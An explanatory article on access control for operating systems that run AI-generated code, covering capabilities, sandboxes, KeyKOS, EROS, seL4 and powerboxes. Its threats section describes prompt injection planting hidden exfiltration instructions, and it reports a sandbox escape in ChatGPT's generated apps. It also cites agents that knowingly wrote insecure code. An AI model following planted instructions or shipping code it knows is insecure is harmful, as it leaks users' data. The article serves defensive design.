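# Security and Permissions in Operating Systems Built Around AI-Generated Software

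## What a generated program may do, and who decides

An operating system, such as Windows, macOS, Linux or Android, runs a computer's other programs and controls their use of its files, network connection and attached devices. Until recently, people wrote nearly every program, and a user who wanted a new one had to find one that already existed. Some computers and phones now let the user describe a program instead. An AI model writes the code, and the machine runs it immediately without anyone reading it. This is a generated program, which some builders say the user has "conjured".

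A generated program is of little use unless it can reach some of its user's files, accounts or devices, but it can damage or leak much of what it reaches. On an ordinary desktop computer, nobody chooses how much access the program gets, and it can reach nearly everything its user can.

The subject here is systems in which a model writes code and the computer runs it on real files. Some experimental systems look similar but have no lasting program to which a user could grant or refuse a file. Coward's *This AI Operating System Hallucinates Pseudo-Software — Even Notepad — On Demand* describes one of them, VibeOS, whose calculator contains no arithmetic code. An AI model generates the look of a calculator, monitors what the user does with it and generates an answer, which may be wrong. Shin, Eslami and Sewak's *Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* (2025) presents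 a Google prototype in which the model receives a description of each click and writes the next screen as a web page. Opening the same folder twice can show different contents, unless the prototype has stored the earlier screen.

### What happens when a program opens a file

A program cannot read the disk directly. It has to call the operating system, which checks the request and then opens the file or refuses. Reiher, in *Access Control*, a textbook chapter, goes through the check for a program that belongs to a user, X, and needs to read and write one file:

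1. The program makes the call, and the processor passes control to the operating system.
2. The operating system looks up its record of the running program and finds that the program belongs to X.
3. It fetches the file's access control list, a list kept with the file that sets out which users may do what to it.
4. It looks for X on the list. If X is there, it checks whether the entry covers writing as well as reading.
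5. It opens the file or returns an error.

The designers of Unix, the Bell Labs system that much of this practice comes from, could spare only nine bits for each file's permission list. Three bits set whether the file's owner can read, write or execute it, three do the same for a named group, and three for everyone else. Many systems still use those nine bits.

The five steps don't depend on which program made the call. If Maria starts a tax program and a card game, the operating system gives both the same access to her tax return. A running program's authority is everything it can read, change or cause, and both programs have nearly all of Maria's. This is ambient authority, which a program has automatically, without being given it for the task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares it to a building whose doors open automatically for the right people, so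 that nobody has to choose a key.

The practice of granting permissions to user accounts rather than programs dates from machines that many people shared, where the main worry was one user reading another's files. Miller and colleagues add that it survived partly because somebody has to keep the names on a permission list up to date. User accounts rarely change, while programs start and stop all day, so system designers listed accounts. In a 2012 talk to developers, an Apple engineer pointed out that most computers by then had a single user, and gave the example of an imaginary app that shows grass growing. An attacker who took over that app could read the user's email, steal files and collect the full browsing history.

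Cameras and microphones get some extra protection. On Windows 11, according to Microsoft's *Windows camera, microphone, and privacy*, each app from the Microsoft Store has its own camera switch, but all desktop apps share one. Desktop apps are the traditional kind, which users often download from the web. Some of them can reach the camera even when the shared switch is off. For example, according to Microsoft's *Windows desktop apps and privacy*, an app that installs a driver (software that operates a piece of hardware) can access the camera directly. Microsoft offers no setting that reliably keeps a desktop app from accessing most other personal data on the machine, so the only sure way to prevent this is not to install or use the app.

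### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Too much authority can do damage even when every program involved is honest and works as its author intended. The standard example comes from Norm Hardy, who worked at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. His paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file for optional debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to record language feature usage in a file called STAT in the same directory. Customers had no right to write there, so the staff gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and entered it as the debugging file. The operating system allowed the write because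 the compiler had the licence, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy then explains the problems with the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to use them. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some people were entitled to write there. It could refuse only BILL, but other files were sensitive too. The staff added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the customer's, but some of their applications soon needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

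The compiler was what Hardy called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. It held authority from two sources and could not specify which one to use for a given write. The file name identified a file, but the permission to write to it came separately.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names one object and carries the right to use it in stated ways. In Hardy's version of the repair, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it when it writes statistics. A customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for its destination. A customer with no capability for BILL cannot send output there by typing its name, so the compiler needs no list of forbidden files.

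Reiher compares an access control list to a nightclub bouncer who checks each arrival against a list of members, and a capability to a key to the door. With an access control list, the owner of a file can see at once who may use it and can shut somebody out by deleting one entry. But to find everything one user can reach, an administrator would have to check every list on the machine. A person about to run a generated program needs to know what it can reach, and a capability system can determine this from the capabilities the program holds.

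Capabilities also make it practical to give different rights to two programs that the same person starts. Least authority, the rule that a program gets only the authority its task needs, requires this. Under that rule, the card game can access its own saved scores but not the user's tax return.

### Sandboxes, and the parts that must not fail

Mainstream systems have mostly kept their lists and added sandboxes, which are enforced boundaries that limit what the code inside can reach. Android builds its sandbox on the old user check. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that every app gets its own user number, so Android separates apps with the mechanism that once separated people.

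A sandboxed Mac app can read and write freely in its own folder but has no general access to the user's home folder. Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* explains that when the user picks a file in an Open dialog, macOS extends the sandbox to include that file. For wider access, the app needs entitlements, which are permissions that its developer builds into its digital signature. The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026), an explainer on a Mac website, notes that every entitlement weakens the sandbox slightly, and that some apps have so many that they seem free to do almost anything. Apple requires apps sold in the App Store to be sandboxed, according to its *Protecting user data with App Sandbox*. Mac apps from elsewhere don't have to be, and many can't be because the sandbox would stop them from doing their jobs.

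A sandbox is only as secure as the software that enforces it. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system's security rules to hold. Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization*, a course page, says that the component that checks each access must be impossible to bypass, protected from changes by the programs it checks, and small enough for people to verify. On Android, breaking out of the sandbox generally requires compromising the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the kernel is part of the trusted computing base.

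Web browsers also enforce sandboxes, and ChatGPT relies on one to display small apps its model writes. In November, Willison (2026) drew attention to an attack in which a firm called Parameter Labs got past ChatGPT's isolation of these apps and took over user accounts.

The model that writes a program should stay out of the trusted computing base. If only the model's judgement keeps the program from reading the user's mail, anything that misleads the model can give the program access to it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual survey, argues in general terms for the same division between the model, whose output is probabilistic, and a layer of fixed rules that controls what the system does.

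### A program that is five minutes old

Microsoft advises people to install desktop apps only from trusted sources and to read the apps' privacy policies. App stores also review apps, but this is a modest safeguard. Blochberger (2019) observes in *State of the Sandbox* that Apple has to automate much of the checking because there are so many apps, and that apps that break the rules have got through. Still, a conventional app has a named developer with something to lose, and usually some earlier users who would have complained about problems.

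A generated program has no privacy policy, it may be five minutes old, and its user may be the only person who ever runs it. On a Mac, the developer lists the permissions an app requests, called entitlements, and Apple reviews that list for store apps. If a model takes the developer's place, it writes the list for its own code, and only the user is left to question it.

The code is also quite likely to have flaws. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the applications they audited. They began with 9,041 open-source applications in which AI agents had written at least 90% of the code, identified 984 that were web applications live on the internet, and audited a random 200 of those. They counted a flaw only if two of them agreed it was exploitable. Mawson (2026), in *AI app boom exposes cracks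 in the code*, mistakenly applies the 91.0% figure to all 9,000 or so applications, most of which nobody audited.

This evidence does not transfer directly to a program that one person runs at home, because the audited applications faced the whole internet and their most common flaw was a missing check on which visitor may see what. The causes of the flaws still apply, though. More than half of the flaws (55.5%) came from security requirements that the user had not stated and the agent had not supplied, and somebody who asks for a receipt organiser will not state them either. A better model may not be enough. When Deng and colleagues had agents redo 70 of the original tasks, the same flaw came back in 39.5% of runs with the weakest of three GPT-5.6 models, 25.7% with the middle one and 26.2% with the strongest. In about a fifth of the runs that went wrong, the agent noted the risk and produced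 the insecure code anyway. These results are a good reason to put the limits outside the program, where they hold whether or not the code is sound.

### Mistakes, planted instructions and malicious programs

Harm from a generated program can have three sources, and a safeguard against one may do little against another.

Harm will usually come from mistakes rather than attempts to get around the safeguards. The model misinterprets the request or writes a bug, and the program deletes the originals after copying them or sends a file to the wrong person. Even a simple boundary stops a program from mistakenly exceeding its permissions, but it doesn't prevent mistakes made with access the program properly holds.

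Prompt injection is an outsider's text in a document, web page or message that an AI model wrongly follows as an instruction. It can happen while the model is writing the code. Suppose the model looks up a web page on how to lay out a PDF, and the page contains a hidden line about sending copies to a certain server. The finished program may then send those copies every week, even though it contains no AI model. Injection can also happen while the program runs, if the program uses a model to interpret what it reads. The model is then in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it has the user's authority and takes a stranger's text as input.

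Older kinds of injection have a dependable remedy, such as a web framework that parses a page exactly and removes any code that should not be there. Komoroske's *Bits and Bobs 9/2/25* (2025) explains that this does not work for prompt injection because only a language model can parse ordinary language, and the text can trick that model. The consequences depend on what the generated code can reach. Zechner (2025), who let a model write code and run it inside web pages, points out that such code can read everything on the page, including stored data and some login cookies, and send it elsewhere with a single call.

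Other programs come from people who generated them or wrote them by hand and passed them on with bad intent. Trying out such a program reveals little about whether it is safe. In an example from an InfoQ talk, a function adds an exclamation mark to a piece of text. A second version also reads a private key from the disk and sends it over the network, but the user sees the same output. Published malware advisories rose 69% compared with 2024, according to a March 2026 GitHub report quoted in Van Cutsem's *Designing Least-Authority JavaScript Apps*. An attacker can study a sandbox and search for a hole that a bug would hit only by accident, so a boundary that is good enough for programs a user asked for may be too weak for programs from strangers.

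### Private data, a network and unknown code

Alex Komoroske, who runs the software company Common Tools, argues in *Why Aggregators Ate the Internet* (2025) that a system can support any two of sensitive data, network access and untrusted code, "but never all three". His reason is that untrusted code with access to both the data and the network could steal everything and send it anywhere. He calls this constraint the iron triangle.

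The claim makes more sense as one about what a system can combine safely. It is false if taken literally, because a Windows desktop app from an unknown developer can have all three, though the user then loses the protection. As a claim about safety, it describes familiar designs well. A browser runs strangers' code with a network connection but keeps it away from the user's files. A program with no connection can read private files but can't send them out.

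Komoroske defines untrusted code as software from developers the user does not know. Mark Murphy, who writes books on Android programming, objected in a comment on Techdirt's *How One 1990s Browser Decision Created Big Tech’s Data Monopolies* that "untrusted" refers to not knowing what the code does, whoever wrote it. Murphy's definition is better for generated programs, because the user may know which company's model produced the code and still not know what the code does.

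The triangle also treats network access as all or nothing. Permission to send one file to one person is far narrower than an open connection, and much of the design work on generated programs focuses on such narrow permissions. Komoroske instead proposes attaching the rules to the data rather than the app.

### The receipt program

For example, a user might save photos of her receipts in a folder and ask for a program that reads them, makes a PDF of them every Friday and sends it to her accountant. This one-sentence request involves all three corners of the triangle: her purchases are private, the PDF has to leave the machine, and nobody has read the code.

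| Part of the job | Authority the task needs | Authority an ordinary desktop gives |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the receipts | Read the pictures in one folder, including new ones | Read, change or delete nearly any file of hers |
| Making the PDF | Create one new file a week in one place | Create or overwrite files wherever she can |
| Running on Fridays | Start once a week and stop when finished | Start at any time and keep running |
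| Sending the PDF | Send that file to the accountant's address | Connect to any server; with her mail password, read and send any mail |
| Anything else | None | Other programs' data, such as her browsing history, and often the camera |

The right-hand column varies a little between operating systems. macOS, for instance, blocks an app from listing certain protected folders until the system's privacy controls allow it. But the gap between the columns is wide enough on every system to allow all the damage described above. A bug could empty the wrong folder, and text planted in a web page or printed on a receipt could lead to her mailbox being copied to somebody else's server.

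With only the middle column, the program could do neither. It could still do harm by leaving out half the receipts, or by including in the PDF the accountant receives a photo of her passport that she had saved in the wrong folder.

The middle column is also hard to express on an ordinary desktop. Settings there cover a whole folder, the camera or the network, and can't be narrowed to "this PDF, to this address, on Fridays". Choosing files in a dialog works well when the user is at the machine, but she may be away on Friday afternoon, so her permission has to last from week to week. Somebody then has to remember to revoke it when she changes accountants.

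## KeyKOS, EROS and seL4: operating systems made of capabilities

Some operating systems have no access control lists. A program on these systems can use only the capabilities it holds, and it starts with the few that somebody gave it. These systems can give the receipt program the narrow permissions it needs: one folder to read, one place to write and one address to send to.

The idea of capabilities dates from 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn published *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, credits them with the word "capability". In their design, each computation had a list of capabilities. A program chose one by passing its position in the list to the supervisor, which did the job of today's kernel. The program couldn't write an entry itself, but it could start a subordinate program with a separate list.

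Several groups built capability machines in the years that followed. One group, at Berkeley, wrote a capability system for the CDC 6400, a large computer. Butler Lampson and Howard Sturgis report in *Reflections on an Operating System Design* that the designers had serious trouble keeping the system's layers protected from one another after adding levels to the memory hierarchy, the arrangement of faster and slower storage.

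### Keys and slots in KeyKOS

Norm Hardy and others designed KeyKOS at Tymshare, the company whose compiler overwrote its billing file. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, dates the start of the work to 1975 and the first commercial use to January 1983. Tymshare wanted to let customers who distrusted each other share a machine around the clock, and to bill each of them accurately.

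KeyKOS calls its capabilities keys and stores them separately from ordinary data. A page holds 4,096 bytes of code or data, and a node has 16 slots that each hold one key. Programs can copy a key from slot to slot, but only the kernel can read or set the bits inside it. A program can't get access to the billing file by guessing the number that identifies it, because a number in a page never becomes a key.

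A running program has 16 general slots for its keys and a few special slots. One special slot holds the key to the program's own memory, and another holds a key to a meter, which sets how much processor time the program may use. Disk space is limited in a similar way, through keys to "space banks" of limited size.

Apart from computing in its own memory, a program can act only by invoking a key:

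1. The program selects a key it holds and makes up a message. The message contains a number for the requested operation, up to 4,096 bytes of data and up to four more of the program's keys.
2. If the program wants an answer, the kernel adds a key that the recipient can use to reply.
3. The kernel delivers the message to whatever the selected key designates. It doesn't look up the user or consult a list, because holding the key is the permission.
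4. The recipient does the work and replies. It can keep the keys that came with the message.

Two programs can hold different keys to the same object. One key might allow reading and writing, and another only reading. A key can also carry a small number that the holder can't change, which lets the service receiving a request distinguish its clients. This is enough to build the permission that ordinary desktop settings can't express. The receipt program would hold a key to a mailing service but no key to the network. For requests made with that key's number, the mailing service would accept one PDF a week and send it to the accountant.

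The kernel guarantees only that the program can't go around the mailing service. The service has to apply the weekly limit and the address correctly, so it is part of the trusted computing base, along with the kernel. KeyKOS's designers kept the kernel small, at about 20,000 lines of C and under 2,000 lines of assembly code.

### Saving everything, including permissions

Every few minutes, KeyKOS saves the state of the whole machine. It briefly pauses all programs to find the memory pages that have changed, then lets them continue while it writes those pages to one of two reserved areas of the disk. It then copies the pages to their permanent places and uses the other area for the next save. At a trade show in 1990, Key Logic, which had taken over KeyKOS, unplugged a running machine whenever visitors asked. Within 30 seconds of power returning, the machine was working again with the same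 windows on its screen.

The saved state includes running programs and the keys they hold, so a KeyKOS program continues, with all its permissions, until somebody deliberately destroys it. This suits a job that runs every Friday, but a generated program that its user has forgotten also keeps its access. The saves cannot be used to undo a mistaken deletion, because the next save records the deletion too.

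Jonathan Shapiro led the development of EROS, a redesign of KeyKOS for ordinary PC processors. In slides on the design, Shapiro, Smith and Farber rank security and integrity as the first priority and performance as the fifth. EROS checks its data for consistency before each save, because otherwise it could save a corrupted state and return to it after every restart. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* (Shapiro, Farber and Smith, 1996) describes an early version that needed less than 64 kilobytes of kernel code. A later system, CapROS, derives its checkpoints from those of EROS, according to CapROS's *The Checkpoint Mechanism*.

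EROS also has a stricter form of read-only access, called a weak capability. Suppose the receipt program has an ordinary read-only capability to a folder, and the folder contains capabilities to the files in it. If those allow writing, the program could take one out and change the file. UNSW's course notes *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002) explain that any capability a program obtains through a weak one becomes read-only and weak itself, so the limit applies to everything in the folder and its subfolders.

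### Revocation through a forwarder

In KeyKOS and EROS, nobody can simply reach into a program's slots and remove a capability. Somebody who may want to withdraw access later has to prepare for it by putting an intermediate object between the program and the thing it uses. Miller and colleagues set out the method with a pair of small objects, which would work like this for the receipt program:

1. The user's software creates a forwarder that passes every message on to the mailing service, and a control that can switch the forwarder off.
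2. It gives the program a capability to the forwarder and keeps the control.
3. The program uses the forwarder as if it were the mailing service.
4. When the user changes accountants, her software operates the control, and the forwarder drops its capability to the service.

After step 4, the program still has its capability, but messages sent through it are no longer delivered. If it has passed the capability to a second program, that program loses access too, because it only ever had a capability to the forwarder.

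But the forwarder has to be there from the start. A user who gave a program a direct capability to her mail can't add one afterwards. An operating system for generated programs could avoid this by automatically creating a forwarder for every permission, though each use of a permission would then require an extra message. Revocation also can't recover anything the program has already copied.

### How a constructor certifies a program

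A user may want to run someone else's program to sort her financial records without the program's author getting a copy of them. Lampson named this problem in his 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Confinement is a guarantee that a program can pass data out only through channels it was given.

Capabilities alone don't provide that guarantee. Hardy (1986), in *Computer security system*, a patent on part of KeyKOS, points out that a user who gives a stranger's program a key to her data can't be sure the program's author won't steal the data. If the author instead gives her a key to the program, he can't be sure she won't steal the code. Hardy's solution was a trusted object called a factory. The author puts the program and its starting keys into the factory and seals it, and afterward can't change or inspect what is inside.

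EROS calls this object a constructor. A user can find out from it whether the programs it makes are confined, before she gives one any data:

1. The author gives the constructor the program's code and the capabilities it should start with.
2. The constructor examines each capability. It accepts weak, read-only ones, because the program can't send anything through them. It also accepts capabilities to other constructors whose programs are confined. Any capability that could carry data out counts as a hole.
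3. The author seals the constructor.
4. The user's software asks whether there are any holes. It can refuse the program if there are, or accept holes that it already knows about.
5. The constructor starts the program in memory that the user's software supplies. Only then does the user's software give the program a capability to her private files.

The constructor checks only what the program can reach when it starts, not the code itself, and the kernel prevents the program from acquiring anything more by itself. The method therefore suits programs nobody has read. A confined program has no way to send the user's receipts to a stranger's server, even if a model wrote the code badly or a line hidden in a web page misled the model.

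On a mailing list, Shapiro (2005) and Bas Wijnen discussed a helper program that would have to search a user's files to make predictions for another program. Shapiro objected that hostile code shouldn't have access even to the files' names. Wijnen replied that a constructor could guarantee that the helper had no way to pass on what it read to anyone, including the program it was making predictions for.

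According to the UNSW course notes, EROS's confinement also has a formal proof. The proof covers a mathematical model of the system rather than its C code, so a bug in the kernel could still break confinement.

Confinement suits the receipt program less well. The parts that read the photos and make the PDF can run with no way to send data outside the program, but the accountant has to receive the file. The user would have to allow one outgoing channel, and the program would control what went through it. A key to the mailing service keeps the PDF from going to anyone else, but the program could still put a photo of the user's passport in it.

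### Covert channels

A confined program can still leak data. Lampson's paper discusses a service that handles a customer's data and then sends its owner a bill. The owner needs the bill, but the service could encode some of the data in the amount. It could also alternate between using the processor heavily and leaving it idle. A second program on the same machine could measure the resulting changes in its own speed and decode them as ones and zeros. Lampson called channels like this last one, which were never meant to carry information, covert channels.

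The constructor doesn't detect these channels, because a program can use them with no capability beyond the right to run. Operating systems can reduce some of the leakage by giving each program fixed turns on the processor or clearing shared hardware between turns, but these measures slow the system and rarely close every channel.

Covert channels are mainly a concern with programs from strangers. A program that leaks data by mistake does it in an ordinary way, such as attaching the wrong file. Encoding a card number in processor load has to be deliberate, and the attacker also needs a second program on the machine to receive the signal and send it on.

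### How fast they ran

Many designers expected capability systems to be slow because they rely so heavily on messages between small programs. In 1990 one developer at Key Logic built KeyNIX, a version of Unix that ran on top of KeyKOS. Bomberger and colleagues compared it with Mach 2.5, another Unix-compatible system, on the same kind of machine.

| Operation | KeyNIX | Mach 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Get a program's own identification number | 12,000 per second | 30,000 per second |
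| Open and close a file | 714 per second | 2,777 per second |
| Create a new process and end it | 64 per second | 10 per second |
| Load a new program into a process | 151 per second | 12 per second |
| Send data through a pipe and back | 0.588 MB per second | 1.05 MB per second |
| Run a test program that uses the disk | 4 seconds | 26 seconds |

KeyNIX was slow at opening files because its developer had made each file a separate program as an experiment. This added four switches between programs to a heavily used part of the code. Bomberger and colleagues, who worked on KeyKOS, call the comparison limited.

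Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999) compared EROS with Linux by timing individual operations that do similar work on both systems, such as sending a message from one program to another. The times were generally comparable. Timings of single operations don't establish how fast a whole application would run, but together with the KeyKOS results they make slowness an unlikely reason that so few people ever used these systems.

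### Three objections, and the replies to them

Computer scientists also had doubts in principle. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller and colleagues reply to three of them.

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities and access control lists are not equivalent, because they differ in how permissions change. Textbooks often draw permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. An access control list stores a column and a capability system stores a row, so they appear to hold the same information. But the table shows permissions only at a single moment. With capabilities, a program can start another program and pass on part of its own access without anybody updating a list. On a computer that creates programs all day, this is the most important difference between the two.

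Another objection is that capabilities spread without control, because any program can pass its own to others. Paul Karger wrote in 1988 of "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". Miller and colleagues answer that a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach, so two groups of programs that start with no connection can't create one. They add that Karger acknowledged in the same work that KeyKOS achieved confinement with its factories.

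The last is that nobody can revoke a capability. Miller and colleagues agree that this is literally true, but answer that a forwarder can provide revocation. Miller and Shapiro explain in *Paradigm Regained* that revocation had seemed impossible in published proofs because the proofs covered only which program held which permission, and left out what the programs in between, such as forwarders, would do with a message.

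In 2015 Jerry Leichter complained on a cryptography mailing list that the paper by Miller and colleagues "cheats a bit" by answering each criticism with an extension to the model and a new implementation. The complaint is weak on confinement, since KeyKOS had factories long before the paper appeared. It is stronger on revocation, because the owner of a file with an access control list can always delete an entry, whereas a forwarder works only if someone set it up in advance.

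### Why they stayed rare

Existing software was a large obstacle. Theodore Ts'o (1999), a Linux developer, wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list that capabilities would end any hope of compatibility with POSIX.1, the standard for the calls that Unix programs make. The calls that open, delete or rename a file, or accept a network connection, would each need a capability as an extra argument. He did see a benefit in that a program could no longer use an administrator's rights by accident.

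KeyNIX showed a way around this. It ran compilers and a graphical window system that its developer had copied unchanged from another Unix. But Unix programs are written to assume they can open any of their user's files by name. A compatible layer has to allow that, which gives the programs back their ambient authority inside the layer.

Drivers and desktop software were missing too. In a 1999 status report, Shapiro described EROS as fast but with "minimal applications". It did not yet have TCP/IP, the software a computer needs to use the internet. Hardware makers write drivers for the systems their customers have, and customers choose systems that work with their hardware, so a new operating system starts at a disadvantage even if it protects files well.

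Somebody also has to decide which capabilities each program gets. On Unix nobody does, because each program gets all of its user's permissions. On KeyKOS, the experts who assembled each service decided. A home user with thirty programs would have to make that decision thirty times, unless the system could work out the permissions from her ordinary actions, such as choosing a file.

A generated program has no old code to convert, and a model can write it for whatever calls the system offers. The model can also draft the program's list of capabilities, but the user still has to judge whether the list is reasonable. The system still needs drivers.

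### seL4: revocation and device access

seL4 is a capability kernel from Australia, first proved correct in 2009. Like KeyKOS, it lets a program act only through capabilities that the kernel stores, but it keeps a record of where each one came from. When a program copies a capability, with the same rights or fewer, the kernel enters the copy under the original in a structure called the capability derivation tree. A program with the original can then tell the kernel to revoke the copies. The kernel deletes all of them, whichever programs they have ended up in.

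This kind of revocation doesn't require a forwarder set up in advance. The revoking program must hold the original capability, though, so the system's builder should leave originals with trusted software and give other programs only copies.

The tree also covers memory. When the machine starts, its first program receives capabilities to all the free memory and turns pieces of it into other objects, including new programs. Revoking the capability to a piece of memory destroys everything made from it. A desktop built on seL4 could create each generated program from its own piece of memory and later remove the whole program in one operation.

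Devices can bypass these protections unless the hardware limits them. A disk controller or network card can write to memory without involving the processor, which speeds up large transfers. The kernel's usual protection applies only to what the processor does, so a driver that gives its device the wrong address could cause it to overwrite any program or the kernel. Many computers have a component called an IOMMU that checks every memory access a device makes. On machines whose IOMMU seL4 supports, a driver runs as an ordinary program, and capabilities control which memory its device can reach.

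### What the seL4 proofs cover

Three main proofs about seL4 matter when it runs a program nobody has read. Functional correctness means that the kernel's code does what its formal specification states. Integrity means that a program can't change data without a capability that allows it. Confidentiality means that a program can't learn information without authorisation. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, has finished all three for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design found in most phones. It completed functional correctness in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026.

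seL4's proofs assume that the hardware behaves as its makers specify, that some assembly code and the boot code are correct, and that devices don't write to memory they shouldn't, either because direct memory access is off or because an IOMMU limits it. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so covert channels that depend on timing remain. Somebody also has to give out the right capabilities. If a user gives a generated program access to her whole mailbox, seL4 will let the program use all of it.

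Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) reports that the original seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Few organisations would put that much work into any program, and nobody would do it for a small one such as a receipt organiser.

### Proofs written by AI

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the firm Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, wrote the proofs and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proof.

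Claude's result is much narrower than seL4's. The libraries it worked on already had test programs that feed them many unusual inputs to see whether they crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these programs, once compiled, exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. A library that passes could still return wrong answers or crash in code that the test programs don't run.

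The seL4 team therefore spent its 20 person-years proving that a kernel does everything in its specification, whereas Claude spent a few weeks proving that many programs never fail in certain ways. The proof about the libraries still helps people who run generated programs, because these programs rely heavily on shared code to read images or unpack files, and memory errors in that code are a common way for a malicious file to take over a program.

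A closer comparison with seL4 is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), a paper from MIT first published in September 2026 and revised in October. The two researchers used Claude to prove properties of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel that wasn't designed for proof. The work took 102 days, starting from only the idea. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of C and assembly, but nobody has to read it because a program checks it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to Claude were about three times as long as their paper. They also found 11 bugs in xv6.

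A user of xv6 can run an unverified program, such as one generated by AI, in a sandbox. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that, whatever code the program contains, it can't corrupt the kernel and can change only files that were already open when it started. An open file inherited from another program is close to a capability, because it both identifies the file and permits its use. Unlike seL4's confidentiality proof, theirs doesn't yet show that one program can't leak data to another.

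Other groups have extended such proofs to software in everyday use. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, as it runs on Arm processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the processor design in most PCs.

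Kleppmann hopes that models will prove their own programs correct, and he would then prefer their code to code that people write by hand. A false proof poses little danger, because the checker is small and rejects it. The difficulty is deciding what to prove. A computer checks the Signal proofs, which are about 6.5 million lines long, but people have to trust the 26,000 or so lines of specifications and processor rules that the proofs depend on. A user who asks for a receipt organiser in one sentence hasn't specified which photos count as receipts. The model could write that specification too, but the user would have to read it instead of the code.

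A kernel or a sandbox is a better subject for proof because its rules are the same for every program. Experts can write the specification once, and a proof that took months protects every program the machine runs afterwards. With AI writing the proofs, a small team can now attempt such a proof for an operating system less famous than seL4.

### Fuchsia

Google has brought capabilities further into consumer products than KeyKOS or EROS did. Its Fuchsia operating system, which became public in 2016, has a kernel called Zircon. A program refers to each kernel object by a handle, a number that has meaning only inside that program. The kernel records which object the handle refers to and what the program may do with it, so another program can't gain access by copying the number. A program can duplicate a handle with the same rights or fewer if the handle's rights allow it, and can send a handle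 to another program.

In Fuchsia, each unit of software, called a component, comes with a file that lists the capabilities it needs. The component above it has to route those capabilities to it, and it cannot use any that aren't routed. Fuchsia has no file system that every program sees automatically. To support existing software, Google's engineers built a layer that runs Linux programs, much as KeyNIX ran Unix ones.

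In May 2021 Google began replacing the original Linux-based software on its first Nest Hub, a smart home display, with Fuchsia. Other Nest Hub models followed. Google laid off some of the Fuchsia team in January 2023 but continued to develop the system in public. Through 2025 it sold no phone or laptop that ran Fuchsia.

A smart display is an easy product to build on a capability system. Google knew its hardware, and owners didn't install desktop programs, so engineers could set every component's permissions before the device left the factory. A computer that generates programs on request has to set permissions for each new program, with a user who may not know what a capability is.

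## CapDesk and Polaris: granting a file by choosing it

A user who double-clicks a spreadsheet tells the computer which file she wants a program to use. On an ordinary desktop this doesn't affect security, because the program can already open all her other files. In the early 2000s Marc Stiegler, Mark Miller and others built desktops that treated the double-click as permission for the program to open that file. The user didn't have to know what a capability was, and nobody had to decide in advance which files each program could open.

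*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) explains the idea with two Unix commands that can both copy a file. When a user types "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the shell, which is the program that reads her commands, passes the two names to the cp program as text, and cp opens the files. Cp therefore needs permission to open any file she might name. When she types "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens the two files itself and hands them to the cat program already open, so cat could do the job with no other access to her files. Unix still gives both programs all of the user's authority, so the second command is no safer than the first.

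A program that opens files by name needs wide access to the user's files. cp opens the files it copies, so it needs this access itself. In `cat < a > b`, the shell opens both files and passes them to cat, so only the shell needs wide access, and the user has to trust the shell anyway.

### The powerbox, step by step

A powerbox is a trusted file chooser or similar dialog that grants access to exactly the thing the user picks. It does the shell's part of the cat command for people who use windows and a mouse:

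1. The program starts without access to the user's documents. It has only the things it needs on every run, such as its own code, its fonts and somewhere to put temporary files.
2. The user clicks "Open", and the program asks the powerbox for a file. It doesn't name one, and it can't see which files exist.
3. The powerbox, which can reach all the user's files, lists them in a dialog. The program must have no way to alter this dialog or click in it.
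4. The user picks a file.
5. The powerbox gives the program a capability to that file alone. If the user cancels, the program gets nothing.

The user makes the same clicks as on any other desktop. To open a second file, a program has to prompt her again. Repeated prompts may annoy her, but they reveal nothing to the program about the files she hasn't picked.

### CapDesk and the DarpaBrowser

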